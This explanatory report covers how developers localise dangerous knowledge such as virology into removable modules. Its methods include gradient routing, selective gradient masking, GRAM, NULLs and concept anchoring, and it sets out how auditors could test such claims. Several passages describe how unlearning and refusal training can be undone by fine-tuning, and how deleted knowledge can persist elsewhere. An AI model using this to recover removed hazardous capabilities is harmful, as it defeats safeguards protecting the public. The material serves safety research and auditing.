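# Auditing a model whose developer claims its dangerous concepts live in known locations

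## What does it mean to say that a model's dangerous concepts live in known locations?

Large language models learn from vast amounts of text, and some of it, such as text on virology or breaking into computers, can help people do harm as well as good. Since 2024, several research groups have trained models so that knowledge of a chosen subject collects in one part of the model, which the researchers pick in advance and can delete afterwards. A developer who builds a model this way can make a *location claim* to outsiders, stating that a named part of the model holds named dangerous knowledge and that no other part does.

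A hypothetical developer says of its new model, "Virology knowledge sits in module V; the public model runs without V." Vetted laboratories get the version with V. The AI company Anthropic describes a real design like this in *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models*. Anthropic and its partner AE Studio used a method called GRAM to give research models four removable modules, one of them for virology. Anthropic has not applied GRAM to any of its Claude models. No outside auditor appears to have published a test of a location claim about any model, so the evidence so far comes from researchers testing their own methods and from studies of ordinary models.

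### What is inside the model

A language model is a long calculation. Its *parameters*, or weights, are numbers that are set during training and then stay fixed. CFG's *Beyond the binary*, a policy paper on open models, describes them as capturing what the model has learned. *Activations* are the intermediate results of the calculation, and they change with every input. The calculation passes through a stack of *layers*, each of which takes the activations from the layer below and adds to them. Some models divide part of each layer into *experts*, which are separate blocks of parameters, and a small router picks a few of them for each token (a word or part of one). Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, an open model, has 256 experts in every layer and routes each token to eight of them.

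Module V could be a handful of added experts, or extra neurons (the small units inside a layer), as in GRAM. *Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025) reserved only 64 of the 4,096 neurons in each layer for biology, plus one of the 32 attention heads, the units that pass information between tokens. *Ablation* means setting such a part to zero, or deleting it, to see what the model can no longer do. *Fine-tuning* means training a finished model further, usually on much less text, which changes its parameters again.

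Ordinary training doesn't store knowledge of virology in any particular place. *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026), a survey, reports that individual facts end up entangled with one another across millions or billions of parameters. V exists only because the developer arranged the training to produce it. One way to do this is gradient routing, which controls which parameters each piece of text can change (Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues, *Gradient Routing*, 2024).

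*Data filtering*, one of two older ways to keep virology out of a public model, leaves the dangerous text out of the training data. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) dropped every document that contained at least two terms from a blocklist, about 8% of the main training set. A milder variant sent some of the flagged documents to a classifier for a second check. The filtered models, with 6.9 billion parameters each, substantially resisted fine-tuning on up to 300 million tokens of biothreat-related text. Filtering is the standard of comparison for every other kind of removal because the filtered model never learned the material. But each training run yields only one model, so a developer who wants versions with and without virology has to train twice.

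*Unlearning* changes a finished model's parameters until it stops showing the unwanted knowledge. One widely used method, RMU, trains the model to move its activations on the unwanted text toward a random direction and keep its activations on other text unchanged. Often this only hides the knowledge. In *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control*, Jin, Ma and colleagues (2026) applied RMU to Qwen3.5, and its score on WMDP-Bio, a four-choice test on which guessing scores 25%, fell from 83.2% to 44.1%. Fine-tuning the model on 250 million tokens of ordinary instructions, with the life-science material removed, brought the score back up to 78.3%. In an experiment in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (2025), unlearned models relearned quickly under fine-tuning, but fresh networks trained to imitate them relearned much more slowly, so the old parameters probably retained information that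 did not show in the models' outputs.

### A place in the parameters or a place in the activations

A developer who speaks of a "location" might mean something other than a block of parameters. Researchers also locate concepts in activations, where the location is a direction: a fixed list of numbers *v* such that the activations *z* point along *v* to the extent that the concept is in play. (A concept too rich for one direction gets several, which together form a subspace.) Removing the concept then means subtracting that component on every run:

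z′ = z − (z·v)v, where v has length 1.

In *Sparse Concept Anchoring for Interpretable and Controllable Neural Representations*, Fraser and Wielopolski (2025) tried this on small networks that compress and reconstruct colours. They tied red to a direction they had chosen before training. When they switched on the subtraction, the reconstruction error for red rose from zero to 0.28, while the reconstructions of lime and purple did not change.

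The difference matters for a public release because the subtraction is a step in running the model, and anyone who holds the parameters can skip it. Permanent removal means zeroing the parameters that write to the direction or read from it. When Fraser and Wielopolski did that, they broke cyan along with red, because nothing in the training had kept the network from using the same dimension for both. They got a clean deletion only after adding a training term that pushed colours away from the reserved dimension. *Intervening on Sparse, Anchored Concepts*, a post about the same work, says that ablation requires "exclusivity", meaning that nothing else uses the location. A location claim needs the converse, that the knowledge is nowhere else. A colour network with four or five internal dimensions is weak evidence for either property in a language model. The invented developer's V is a location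 in the parameters.

### Knowing virology and doing harm with it

If the developer is right, V holds *knowledge* of a subject. Outsiders worry about *capability*. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026), the technical paper on GRAM, informally defines a capability as the ability to perform a particular type of task. A model can have a capability without holding the relevant knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues found that their filtered models, which had not absorbed the dangerous material, could still use it when it appeared in the prompt, as it would if the model had a search tool. In such a case, the location claim is true, but the public is less safe than the claim suggests.

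Removing dangerous knowledge also removes useful knowledge. When Jin and colleagues moved biology into new experts, deleted them and cleaned up the remainder, the models' scores on MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, dropped by a few points. Ten biology and health subjects make up 15% of that test and accounted for 57–75% of the drop. Anthropic concedes that some dual-use capabilities may be so mixed up with general knowledge that no method separates them cleanly. The tests also measure the danger only indirectly, since WMDP-Bio consists of harmless questions that experts wrote as proxies for hazardous ones.

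### Five claims in one sentence

The developer's claim contains at least five assertions, and each can be false while the others are true. This breakdown is original to this report.

| Part | What the developer asserts | What would refute it |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | The model that auditors examine is the model the public uses | The parameters in service, or the setting that turns V off, differ from those the auditors saw |
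| Presence | V holds virology knowledge | Attaching V to a copy that lacks virology brings no virology back |
| Exclusivity | Without V, the rest of the model cannot supply the knowledge | Without V, the model still answers virology questions, or regains the answers with far less fine-tuning than a model trained on filtered data needs |
| Coverage | "Virology" includes everything dangerous that the claim is taken to cover | The public model gives serious help with a danger outside V, such as anthrax, which is a bacterium |
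| Persistence | All of this stays true after further training and in deployment | Virology returns after a routine update, or the serving system switches V on for an unvetted user |

The exclusivity row compares the model with a filtered one because a determined person can teach virology to almost any model. Roland and colleagues expect even filtered models to recover partially once the attacker has enough text and computing power. Recovery therefore refutes the exclusivity claim only if it takes unusually little text or computing power compared with a filtered model.

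Confirming which model is in use takes more care here than with an ordinary model. GRAM lets a developer serve everybody from one set of parameters and switch modules on or off at the time of use, so four modules give 16 possible versions. An auditor who confirms that the right file is on the server still doesn't know whether V is off. This problem doesn't arise if the developer publishes the parameters with V deleted.

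### Why presence does not give exclusivity

Suppose the model stores its virology knowledge twice, once in V and once in the remaining parameters. Adding V to a copy that has no virology knowledge lets the copy answer virology questions, so presence holds. But the original model can still answer them after V is deleted, so exclusivity fails.

Jin and colleagues' own results include a partial example of this. They took three existing models, added eight new experts to every layer, and trained the models to move biology knowledge into these experts. One of the models, Intern-S2, then scored 79.4% on WMDP-Bio. Deleting the new experts lowered the score to 64.3%, whereas deleting the same number of old experts at random left it at about 78.9%. The new experts clearly held biology knowledge, but 64.3% is still far above guessing, and scores after deletion alone ranged from 62.9% to 70.2% across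 the three models.

To lower the score further, the team ran a light round of RMU on what remained. On Qwen3.5, this brought the score down to 32.4%, and reattaching the experts raised it to 80.8%. That increase is very strong evidence that the experts contain the dangerous knowledge, but much weaker evidence that only they do, because the remainder might contain a second copy that RMU had merely suppressed. One control experiment suggests it does. When the team fine-tuned the cleaned remainder by itself on ordinary instructions, its score rose to 63.0%, almost exactly what it had been before the cleaning.

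Their recommended procedure does better. They fine-tune with the new experts attached, so that the experts absorb most of what the model relearns, and then delete them. After this, the public version of Qwen3.5 scores 42.8%, and the public version of Intern-S2 scores 55.0%, up from 29.6% before fine-tuning. Qwen3.5's score on the corresponding cybersecurity test did not rise. So persistence seems to be a matter of degree, and it varies with the subject and the model. Roland and colleagues did not test it against the instruction training that commercial models go through.

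Studies of ordinary models give further reason to expect duplicates. Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg (2026), in *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process*, gave two models prompts such as "The mother tongue of Angela Merkel is" and looked for the smallest set of layers that had to process the name for the model to answer. To rule a layer out, they fed it activations from a prompt about somebody else and checked that the answer stayed the same. They then searched for a different set of layers that would also work, and found one in 80.1% of cases for Llama 3.1 8B and 82.7% for Qwen3 8B. It is unclear whether the models normally use these spare routes, but they might well use them after a deletion. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, found that another layer compensated when they ablated an attention layer.

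The parameters a model uses to recall a fact can also depend on the form of the question. In *LMs as Task-Specific Knowledge Bases*, Elhelo, Globerson and Geva (2026) searched for the parameters behind a single fact in different formats, such as open questions and multiple choice. In one model, tested on countries' official languages, ablating the parameters for one format cut accuracy on that format by 29–89% and on the other formats by at most 8%. A developer could therefore ablate V and show that accuracy on multiple-choice virology questions collapses, while the model can still give the same facts in answer to open questions. A wrong answer also doesn't prove that the model has lost a fact. In *Can a Language Model Learn Facts Continually in Its Weights?* (2026), facts that a model could no longer produce in answer to any test question still kept about 69% of the increase in probability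 they had gained when the model learned them.

None of these last three groups of models had a module V, and training with one may change the results. Nardo (2025) argues in *Gradient routing is better than pretraining filtering* that it does, because a model that can always draw on the designated part has no pressure to store the same knowledge elsewhere. A commenter on the post doubted this and gave about a 63% chance that the rest of the network would still learn significantly more than under filtering, because the training signal passing back through the designated part would teach the layers before it. Shilov and colleagues found little leakage of this general kind, but their models had at most 64 million parameters, and the disagreement remains open for models of commercial scale.

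### Why make the claim, and why want it

The strongest motive is the release of *open weights*, parameters that anyone can download. A developer cannot take them back, and people can fine-tune the safeguards away, as the US government agency NTIA has pointed out. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), careful filtering of training data is currently the hardest safeguard to remove after release. A public model without V is supposed to resist tampering nearly as well as a model trained on filtered data, while the developer keeps the full version.

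Another motive is to keep the full version so that the developer can offer tiered access. A vaccine laboratory could get the model with V, and the general public could get the model without it. In Roland and colleagues' experiments, GRAM produced five such versions using a fifth of the training computation that filtering needed. A developer could also present the claim to a regulator as evidence that a model is fit to release. This use depends most on someone outside the company being able to check the claim.

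An outsider has good reason to prefer such a claim to "the model refuses". Refusal training and output filters leave the stored knowledge in place, so a persistent user may still get at it, and a tester who tries a thousand prompts without success has learned little about the next one. The location claim names V, so it predicts what should happen if a tester with access to the parameters deletes V and fine-tunes what is left. The developer also fixes the location beforehand. Normally there is no independent record of which parameters hold which knowledge, so a researcher who checks one search method against another learns only whether the two agree. *LACUNA* (2026), a testbed for unlearning methods, avoids this problem by assigning the location before the model sees the data. Naming V in advance gives an auditor a similar record, although it shows only where the developer meant the knowledge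 to go.

Developers may call all this a "commitment", which can mean two things here. In everyday use, a commitment is a promise, and the developer's statement about V is a promise that outsiders could check. In cryptography, a commitment is a short value computed from a file that fixes the file's contents without revealing them. If the developer publishes such a value for the public model's parameters and later swaps in different ones, anyone able to check the parameters against that value can detect the change. This helps confirm which model is being examined, but it doesn't show whether virology is in V or anywhere else, so a developer can make a cryptographic commitment to a model that breaks its promise.

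## How can a model be trained so that chosen knowledge sits in a known place?

Ordinary training scatters knowledge because every text can change every parameter. The model predicts the next token, and the training program computes a *loss*, a number that is high when the prediction was poor. The program then works backwards through the layers to compute a *gradient* for each parameter, which shows how a small change in that parameter would change the loss. It shifts every parameter slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. Training on a virology paper therefore changes parameters throughout the model, so a developer who wants to keep virology knowledge in one place has to change this process.

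### Gradient routing

Gradient routing modifies the backward step of training. The developer first labels each document, or even each token, as belonging to the chosen subject or not. The whole model still helps predict a virology text, but in the backward step a mask blocks that text's gradients everywhere except in the module, so only the module changes. After training, the developer deletes the module.

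In ordinary training, the gradient at a point *v* in the network is a sum over the points *u* that *v* feeds into. *Gradient Routing* puts a weight α in front of each term, and the weight depends on the text *i*:

∂L/∂v = Σᵤ αᵢ(v,u) · ∂L/∂u · ∂u/∂v

If every α is 1, this is ordinary training. An α of 0 blocks the path from *u* back to *v*.

One test of gradient routing used a model with 28 million parameters, trained on children's stories. The target stories were those containing the words "forest", "tree" or "woodland", about 20% of the data. The researchers added neurons to certain layers and, on selected tokens in the target stories, lowered the learning rate of the original neurons in those layers. They then deleted the added neurons and fine-tuned briefly on other stories to repair the damage. When every target story was labeled, a model trained on filtered data was the hardest to retrain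 on them. When some labels were missing, gradient routing beat filtering, both straight after deletion and after retraining on 64 target stories. Gradient routing also worsened performance on all the other stories, and the effect grew with the amount of text routed.

Missing labels spoil filtering because an unlabelled virology paper stays in the training data and the model learns from it. Under gradient routing, that paper also updates the rest of the model (the *core*, from here on), but the core learns less from it than a model trained on filtered data does. The team attributes this to *absorption*. Labelled texts build up useful features in the module, which also runs when the model predicts an unlabelled virology text. The prediction is therefore already fairly good, which leaves little error for the core to learn from.

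Two of their results fit this account. In a model with 303 million parameters, they routed only the token "California" to a single dimension of the activations, and afterwards the tokens for Oregon, Texas and Sacramento also aligned with that dimension. Absorption did not appear in a comparison design where separate experts handled separate sets of text and never ran together, so the target expert could not help with unlabelled text.

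Only one test targeted virology, and it used a model with 0.7 billion parameters. The team routed 20 tokens, including "virus", "RNA" and "vaccine", to 80 neurons in each of the first eight layers. Deleting those neurons damaged the model generally, raising its loss by 1.9 on ordinary web text and by 1.7 on a set of biology text that accompanies the WMDP test. The team repaired the model with 32 steps of fine-tuning on web text, then retrained it on two biology passages. Its loss was then 0.03 above the original level on web text and 0.18 above it on biology. Leaving the 20 routed tokens out of the calculation barely changed the biology figure, so the model had lost more than the ability to predict those words. But the 0.18 gap is modest, and retraining on two passages is a weak attack.

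A smaller experiment in the same paper comes closer to what an auditor would want. The team trained a network to compress images of handwritten digits into 32 numbers, routing the digits 0–4 to the first 16 and the digits 5–9 to the last 16. To check the split, they trained a fresh decoder to rebuild all ten digits from the last 16 numbers alone. It rebuilt 5–9 but produced nearly the same image for every 0–4. They also found that an ordinary network trained on only half the digits could reconstruct the other half well. A model's ability in a subject is therefore a poor guide to whether it learned from texts on that subject, which complicates every measurement below.

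### Selective gradient masking, and what happens when labels are wrong

The original method blocked the signal as it passed backwards through a layer. This distorted the gradients of all the parameters further back and still let target text change some parameters outside the module. Shilov and colleagues fixed both problems with a simpler rule, selective gradient masking, which computes all the gradients normally and then sets the core's gradients to zero just before the update.

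Their method also sorts the training text into three piles instead of two, because real classifiers are often unsure:

| Text | When the model predicts | Module learns | Core learns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidently on the subject | Everything runs | Yes | No |
| Uncertain | Everything runs | Yes | Yes |
| Confidently on something else | Module set to zero | No | Yes |

The *forward mask*, in the bottom row, makes the model predict without the module on text that is clearly about something else. The core learns to work without the module, so deleting it later does little harm. Most text does not have to be classed as clearly unrelated. In the Wikipedia experiment described below, 90% of the non-biology text went into the uncertain pile.

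To test the effect of wrong labels, Shilov and colleagues trained models on children's stories in English and Spanish, with Spanish as the knowledge to remove and some of the Spanish hidden among the uncertain text. They measured *leakage*, which is the amount of Spanish an ordinary model would need to train on to match the model after deletion, as a percentage of the hidden Spanish. In one run, the model trained on 144 million hidden tokens of Spanish. After deletion, it was as good at Spanish as an ordinary model trained on 965,000 Spanish tokens, so leakage was about 0.7%. For filtering, leakage is 100% by definition, because the model learns from everything the filter misses. Leakage was higher in smaller models. In the largest, with 64 million parameters, it stayed below 2% even when 40% of the Spanish was hidden.

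These numbers are impressive, but Spanish and English are easy to separate because they share few words, whereas virology shares most of its vocabulary with the rest of biology. The evidence for the mechanism is also mixed. When Shilov and colleagues switched off the masks and measured the gradients, those from Spanish text were mostly in the module, as absorption predicts. But Spanish text produced gradients in the core that were only slightly smaller than those from English text. They concede that gradient size may not capture what is going on.

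They also varied how often the labels missed Spanish stories and how often they wrongly marked English stories as Spanish. Selective masking removed more knowledge of Spanish than filtering did across most of the range, except where the labels caught every Spanish story. The masked model's English was slightly worse than the filtered model's almost everywhere.

The more realistic test used English Wikipedia and a model with 254 million parameters. The target was biology, which made up 3.7% of the text according to Wikipedia's own topic classifier. One filtered model was trained without biology, and a stricter one also without medicine, chemistry and environmental science. After deletion, the masked model was only as good at biology as an unfiltered model that had used 1% of its training computation, while the filtered models matched one that had used 4–5%. In the neighbouring sciences, the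 masked model did much better than the strictly filtered model and clearly worse than the one that left out only biology. The method also reduced general knowledge to the level of an unfiltered model with 5% less training.

#### Resistance to retraining

Next, Shilov and colleagues retrained the models on a mixture of biology and other text until they were as good at biology as a model with nothing removed.

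| Model | Steps of retraining | Biology tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Unlearning with RMU | 50 | 13 million |
| Filtered, biology only | 325 | 85 million |
| Filtered, biology and neighbouring sciences | 350 | 92 million |
| Selective masking, module deleted | 350 | 92 million |

The masked model took seven times as many steps to relearn biology as the unlearned one, and as many as the strictly filtered one. It might have relearned slowly only because it was a worse model overall, so the team repeated the test against filtered models that they had stopped training early, at the same level of general knowledge. The masked model still needed about as many steps as the model filtered for biology only. But it relearned biology faster in the early steps, which led the team to suspect that some of the knowledge had been removed only superficially.

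Deletion can also push the probabilities of biology words so low that the loss rises by more than the removed knowledge explains. In most of their experiments, Shilov and colleagues therefore trained a small correction to the output probabilities before measuring the loss. An auditor who skipped this step could overestimate how much knowledge the deletion had removed.

#### The cost of strict masking

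Before deletion, the masked Wikipedia model was only as good at biology as an ordinary model with 15% of the training, apparently because a module with 64 neurons per layer had to learn all the biology with almost no help from changes in the core. When the team made the module larger and let biology text update some of the shared parameters, the full model rose to the equivalent of 70% of the training. After deletion, however, it still had the equivalent of 12%, compared with 1% for the strict version. The looser setting strengthened presence but weakened exclusivity, and a developer selling access to the full model will be tempted to choose it because it makes the product better.

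### GRAM: several modules in one model

GRAM, the method behind the hypothetical developer's module V, makes this trade-off adjustable and handles several subjects at once. Roland and colleagues add one small module per subject to every layer, beside the layer's main block of neurons. The output is a sum:

h_out = m₁E₁(h_in) + m₂E₂(h_in) + … + m_N E_N(h_in)

Here *h_in* is what enters that part of the layer, *E₁* is the main block and *E₂* to *E_N* are the modules. Each *m* is a switch set to either 1 or 0, and *m₁* is always 1. During training, the label on the text sets the switches, as GRAM has no learned router. Deleting virology means setting its *m* to 0 in every layer.

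When the model trains on a batch of labelled virology text, the core and the virology module both run. The module always learns from the batch, but the core learns only with a probability that Roland and colleagues call *auxiliary spread*. A second setting applies to general text, on which the model sometimes runs with a randomly chosen module switched on, so that the core works equally well with or without modules.

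#### The compute ratio

Roland and colleagues report nearly everything as a *compute ratio*. They record how the loss of an ordinary model, trained on all the data, falls on each subject over the course of training, and fit a smooth curve to it. For any other model, they look up how early in its training the ordinary model had reached the same loss:

compute ratio = (steps the ordinary model needed to reach this model's loss) ÷ (steps in its whole training)

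Suppose the ordinary model trains for 10,000 steps, and a model with its virology module removed has the same loss on virology papers as the ordinary model had after 6,000 steps. The compute ratio is then 0.6. A raw difference in loss would be harder to interpret, because even a small improvement late in training takes a lot of computation.

Even perfect removal leaves the compute ratio above 0, because much of what it takes to predict a virology paper is grammar, general science and the habits of academic writing, which a model learns from other text. The baseline is therefore the ratio of a model trained on filtered data.

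The effect of auxiliary spread is easiest to see in these units. Roland and colleagues varied it in small models trained on children's stories, and the extremes came out as follows:

| Auxiliary spread | General stories | Topics kept | Topics deleted | Topics deleted, then retrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.90 | 0.88 | 0.69 | 0.78 |
| 1 | 0.97 | 1.04 | 0.89 | 0.97 |

When the core always learned from the labelled stories, everything improved, including the knowledge that deletion was supposed to remove. The right-hand column matters most for exclusivity, since a ratio of 0.97 after retraining means that deletion had almost no lasting effect. Roland and colleagues recommend values between 0.3 and 0.5.

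The setting for general text can also make deletion results misleading. When general text always ran with a module on, the core came to depend on the modules, and deleting them all cut its ratio on general stories to 0.79. Deletion in such a model hurts performance on virology partly because it hurts performance on everything, so a tester has to measure performance on both virology and general text.

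#### Results on stories and on dual-use text

The main story experiment used models with 26 million parameters and stories on 48 topics, four of which had modules. With only the module for alien encounters on, GRAM scored 0.99 on alien stories, the same as a model trained on data filtered to keep that topic. On stories about deadlines, a deleted topic, GRAM scored 0.61 and the filtered model 0.65. Across all the deleted topics, GRAM averaged 0.77 and filtering 0.78. A short retraining raised these averages to 0.86 and 0.87, and raised the average for MaxEnt, an unlearning method, from 0.84 to 0.98.

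The difference also shows in the models' stories. Given an opening in which a boy wakes before dawn to a strange whirring noise, GRAM wrote about a small glowing alien with the alien module on and tiny robots working in the fields with it off. The filtered model also wrote about a robot.

For the realistic test, Roland and colleagues trained models with 800 million parameters on 16 billion tokens of web text, code and scientific papers. They added about 40 million tokens each on virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp, which stood in for a company's private code. GRAM nearly matched filtering on general text, the subjects kept and the subjects removed. It also resisted retraining on about half a million tokens per removed subject roughly as well as filtering did, whereas most of what MaxEnt had suppressed came back. Gradually turning the virology module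 up from 0 to 1 raised the virology score steadily to 0.98 and left general performance flat, which is good evidence that virology knowledge is present in that module.

One rival method did about as well as GRAM. It trains an ordinary model on filtered data, freezes it, and then trains a small add-on called a LoRA adapter on each dangerous subject. An auditor might well prefer this design, because the core model is frozen before any training on labelled virology text. But performance generally fell when all four adapters were on at once, while GRAM's modules combined without loss. The adapters also did badly when labels were missing.

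#### Half the labels missing

For that test, Roland and colleagues trained models with 400 million parameters and removed the labels from half the text. Filtering and LoRA had to treat the unlabelled text as general. GRAM ran this text through the core and all four modules and updated them all. On the removed subjects, GRAM scored 0.60, against 0.85 for both alternatives. Its general performance was slightly lower, at 0.96 against 0.99.

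This is the strongest argument for placing knowledge instead of filtering it out, because nobody can label trillions of tokens perfectly. But the team had to shrink the modules to about an eighth of their usual size to get good results. They attribute the advantage to absorption and say this explanation still needs to be investigated directly.

#### Larger models

Roland and colleagues also trained GRAM at seven sizes from 50 million to 5 billion parameters, with more data for the larger models. At every size it stayed close to a filtered model, and the gap between kept and removed subjects widened as the models grew. The results for the two largest sizes each come from a single run. Resistance to retraining also improved with size, but this was partly due to the test's design, since the attacker's text stayed at half a million tokens while the training data grew a hundredfold.

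The 5-billion-parameter model did better than expected on virology, the subject it was supposed to keep. The team traced this to a change in how they combined gradients from small batches. They had trained smaller models on extra dual-use text to make up for a weakness in the old procedure. For the 5-billion-parameter model, they fixed the weakness but kept the extra text. In a single-run check at 200 million parameters, the new procedure raised the score on kept subjects from 0.75 to 1.11 and left the score on removed subjects at about 0.7. The amount of knowledge a module holds can therefore depend on a detail of the training code that few auditors would think to ask about.

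The compute ratios behind the widening gap compare each model with an ordinary model of the same size. Roland and colleagues point out that in absolute terms the bigger models are still better at the removed subjects. A regulator who cares whether the public model can help with a virus needs to know its absolute ability, which a falling compute ratio doesn't measure. Roland and colleagues measured only loss on text, not answers to questions about dangerous biology, and they call the research preliminary.

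### NULLs: a mask for every source

GRAM needs a separate module for every subject, which is practical for four subjects or twenty but not for millions. *Natively Unlearnable Large Language Models* (Ghosal, Maini and Raghunathan, 2026) describes a design, NULLs, meant to make any single document removable. Every layer has a *backbone* of neurons that run on all text and a large pool of *sink* neurons that run only some of the time. Each source, such as one Wikipedia article, gets a fixed selection of sink neurons, called its mask, which a pseudo-random number generator produces from the source's identifier. Removing a source means never applying its mask again.

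The separation here is supposed to arise from interference between articles, without blocking any gradients. Training on a fact that appears in only one article updates both the backbone and that article's sinks. Other articles constantly overwrite the backbone but disturb those sinks much less, so the sinks learn the fact first. After that, little error remains to train the fact into the backbone. Facts that many articles share get reinforced in the backbone and stay there.

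Ghosal and colleagues trained a billion-parameter model on about 6 million Wikipedia articles. Each layer had 500 backbone neurons and 8,000 sinks, and each article had a mask that turned on 100 of the sinks. To test whether the model knew a fact, they compared the probability of the right answer with the average probability of plausible wrong ones. When they replaced an article's mask with that of the most similar article, the model mostly lost the facts found only in the original article and kept the facts it shared with others. A model retrained without the article behaved much the same.

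Another test came closer to removing a whole subject. It grouped web text into 5,000 clusters by topic and treated the seven Harry Potter books as one more source. With the books' mask off, the model took about as long to relearn them as a model that had never read them took to learn them, whereas fine-tuning reversed the effect of an ordinary unlearning method within ten steps.

For dangerous knowledge, the preference for unique facts is a problem. Virology is spread over thousands of papers, so by design most of it would end up in the backbone unless the developer had declared all of virology a single source before training. Deleting the papers one by one would not work either. Each sink neuron in the Wikipedia model serves about 75,000 articles, and by simple arithmetic, zeroing the neurons of 200 articles would wipe out about 92% of the pool. In their tests, Ghosal and colleagues switched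 masks on and off but left the neurons in place. That is enough for a model kept on a company's servers, but it would not protect published parameters, because anyone who knew or guessed the identifier could apply the mask again. They say that handling removal requests that don't match a source defined in advance is still an open problem.

### Sparse Concept Anchoring: a place in the activations

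The methods so far control which parameters learn from which text or run on it. Sparse Concept Anchoring leaves the updates alone and adds terms to the loss, so that training itself pulls a concept towards a chosen direction in the activations. Fraser and Wielopolski have shown it only on a toy model, the small colour network described earlier, in which the chosen concept is red. The network first scales every activation to length 1, and training then minimises

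loss = reconstruction error + λ₁ · separation + λ₂ · anchor

where the λs set how much each term counts. The separation term is the average of (z·z′)¹⁰⁰ over pairs of activations. It is close to zero unless two activations point almost the same way, so it keeps colours from bunching up. The anchor term is 1 − z·v, which is smallest when the activation *z* points exactly along the chosen direction *v*. It applies only to examples labelled "red". About 83 labels were enough, in a training set of 96,064 samples, and the team made the labels noisy on purpose. Unlabelled shades of red and orange settled near the anchor by themselves.

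One anchor was enough to suppress red while the model was running, but zeroing the weights for the red axis also broke cyan. *Intervening on Sparse, Anchored Concepts* uses R² to measure how closely the damage to each colour follows its similarity to red, where 1 would mean that similarity explains the damage completely. R² was 0.99 for suppression and 0.37 for zeroing the weights.

The extra terms that made clean deletion possible apply to every colour, labelled or not. One of them, max(0, z·v), penalises any activation that points even partly towards red. These terms dominate early in training and clear activations from the red axis. Later they weaken, and the anchor term pulls red onto it. After this training, deletion scored 0.98. The reported networks were the most selective among the best of 60 training runs, so a typical run may be less selective.

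In the toy model, unlike in the language-model methods, the geometry predicts how much damage deletion should do. If deletion sends red in a random direction, the average error should be 1/3, and the measured error was 0.34. An auditor who could derive such a figure beforehand would have a much more precise prediction to test than "performance gets worse". It is unknown whether this carries over to a language model, where information about a concept can travel around an anchored layer or arrive from other tokens in the prompt. The team lists both as open questions.

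### What an auditor can check, and what depends on the labels

All of these methods fix the location before training, but what there is to check, and what the labels have to get right, differs a good deal:

| Method | What the developer names in advance | What an auditor could check | What the labels must get right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient routing and selective masking | Neurons and attention heads in each layer | Delete them, retrain the rest, and compare with a filtered model | Which texts are on the subject; scattered misses do limited harm |
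| GRAM | One module per subject in each layer | The same, for each module and each combination | The same, for every subject |
| LoRA adapters on a filtered model | The adapter | Whether the core alone behaves like a filtered model | Every text, since any miss goes into the core |
| NULLs | A mask computed from the source's identifier | Recompute the mask, and compare with a model trained without the source | How the data divides into sources |
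| Sparse Concept Anchoring | A direction in the activations | Compare the damage from deletion with the predicted error | A few examples, which may be noisy |

The developer could also hand over the labels, masks and settings used in training. A developer who moves knowledge within an already trained model, as Jin and colleagues did, or who only looks for its location after training, cannot offer such a record for what the model learned earlier.

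Such a record would not prove that the knowledge sits only in the chosen place, however. In the 800-million-parameter GRAM model, the core learned from about half of the labelled virology batches by design. In selective masking, the core learns from the whole uncertain pile, and in NULLs the backbone learns from everything. Only the adapter design keeps all the labelled text away from the core. For the others, an auditor has to show by experiment that little of the knowledge stayed in the core or backbone.

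The labels also determine which text counts as virology, and they can miss some of it. Roland and colleagues labelled text by source, so virology papers from the database Europe PMC counted as virology and educational web pages counted as general, whatever they were about. Any virology on those web pages went into both the core and the filtered models used for comparison. GRAM could therefore match a filtered model perfectly even if both had learned more virology than anyone intended. An auditor would have to search the supposedly general text for virology, or build the comparison model with an independent set of labels.

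The good results with missing labels came from tests in which the gaps were unrelated to the text's content. Real classifiers make systematic errors. For example, a filter trained on journal articles might miss every forum post or every paper in Chinese, and the module might then learn nothing that helps to absorb them. Roland and colleagues list such errors as an open question. Ward, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL*, used labels with systematic gaps and still removed the unintended behavior well in most of their tests. However, they call their evidence for absorption weak and warn that removal can fail when what the module learns from labelled cases does not carry over to unlabelled ones.

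## Can a location found after training support the same claim?

Most developers have no module V because they trained their models in the ordinary way. Such a developer could still search the finished model, find some neurons that respond to virology text, and claim that virology is located there. Although this would sound like the same claim to an outsider, all the evidence for it has to come from the search, because nothing in the training pushed virology into those neurons.

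### Neurons, directions and features

The simplest location to name is a single neuron, but one neuron often responds to several unrelated things. A common explanation is *superposition*, the idea that a model represents more concepts than its activations have dimensions. A space with thousands of dimensions has room for a huge number of nearly perpendicular directions, so each concept can have its own direction, which involves many neurons. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on models' internals, caution that superposition is still a hypothesis for large language models. If it is right, deleting a "virology neuron" damages other concepts and leaves much of virology in place.

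A *probe* is a small classifier that researchers train to detect from a model's activations whether a concept is present. A linear probe yields a direction. High accuracy shows that the activations contain the information, but the model may never use it, and the probe may be computing part of the answer itself. Wilam (2026), in *Calibrated concept profiles*, trained probes to tell whether a word such as "for" was performing its function in a Python program or only appearing in a comment or a name. On an untrained network with random weights, probes that read the neurons of one layer had a median accuracy of 80%, compared with 50% for guessing. On the trained model, probes were more than 99% accurate for most of the Python constructs tested, so accuracy could no longer distinguish one construct or layer from another.

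Researchers can test whether the model uses a direction by subtracting it, as in the formula for z′ above, and checking what changes. If nothing changes, the model may still use the concept through a second copy.

A *sparse autoencoder* is a second network that learns to rewrite a model's activations *h* as a sum of a few entries from a large dictionary of directions, *D*. The list *z* says how strongly each entry is present, and training minimises

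loss = ‖h − Dz‖² + λ · (sum of the absolute values in z)

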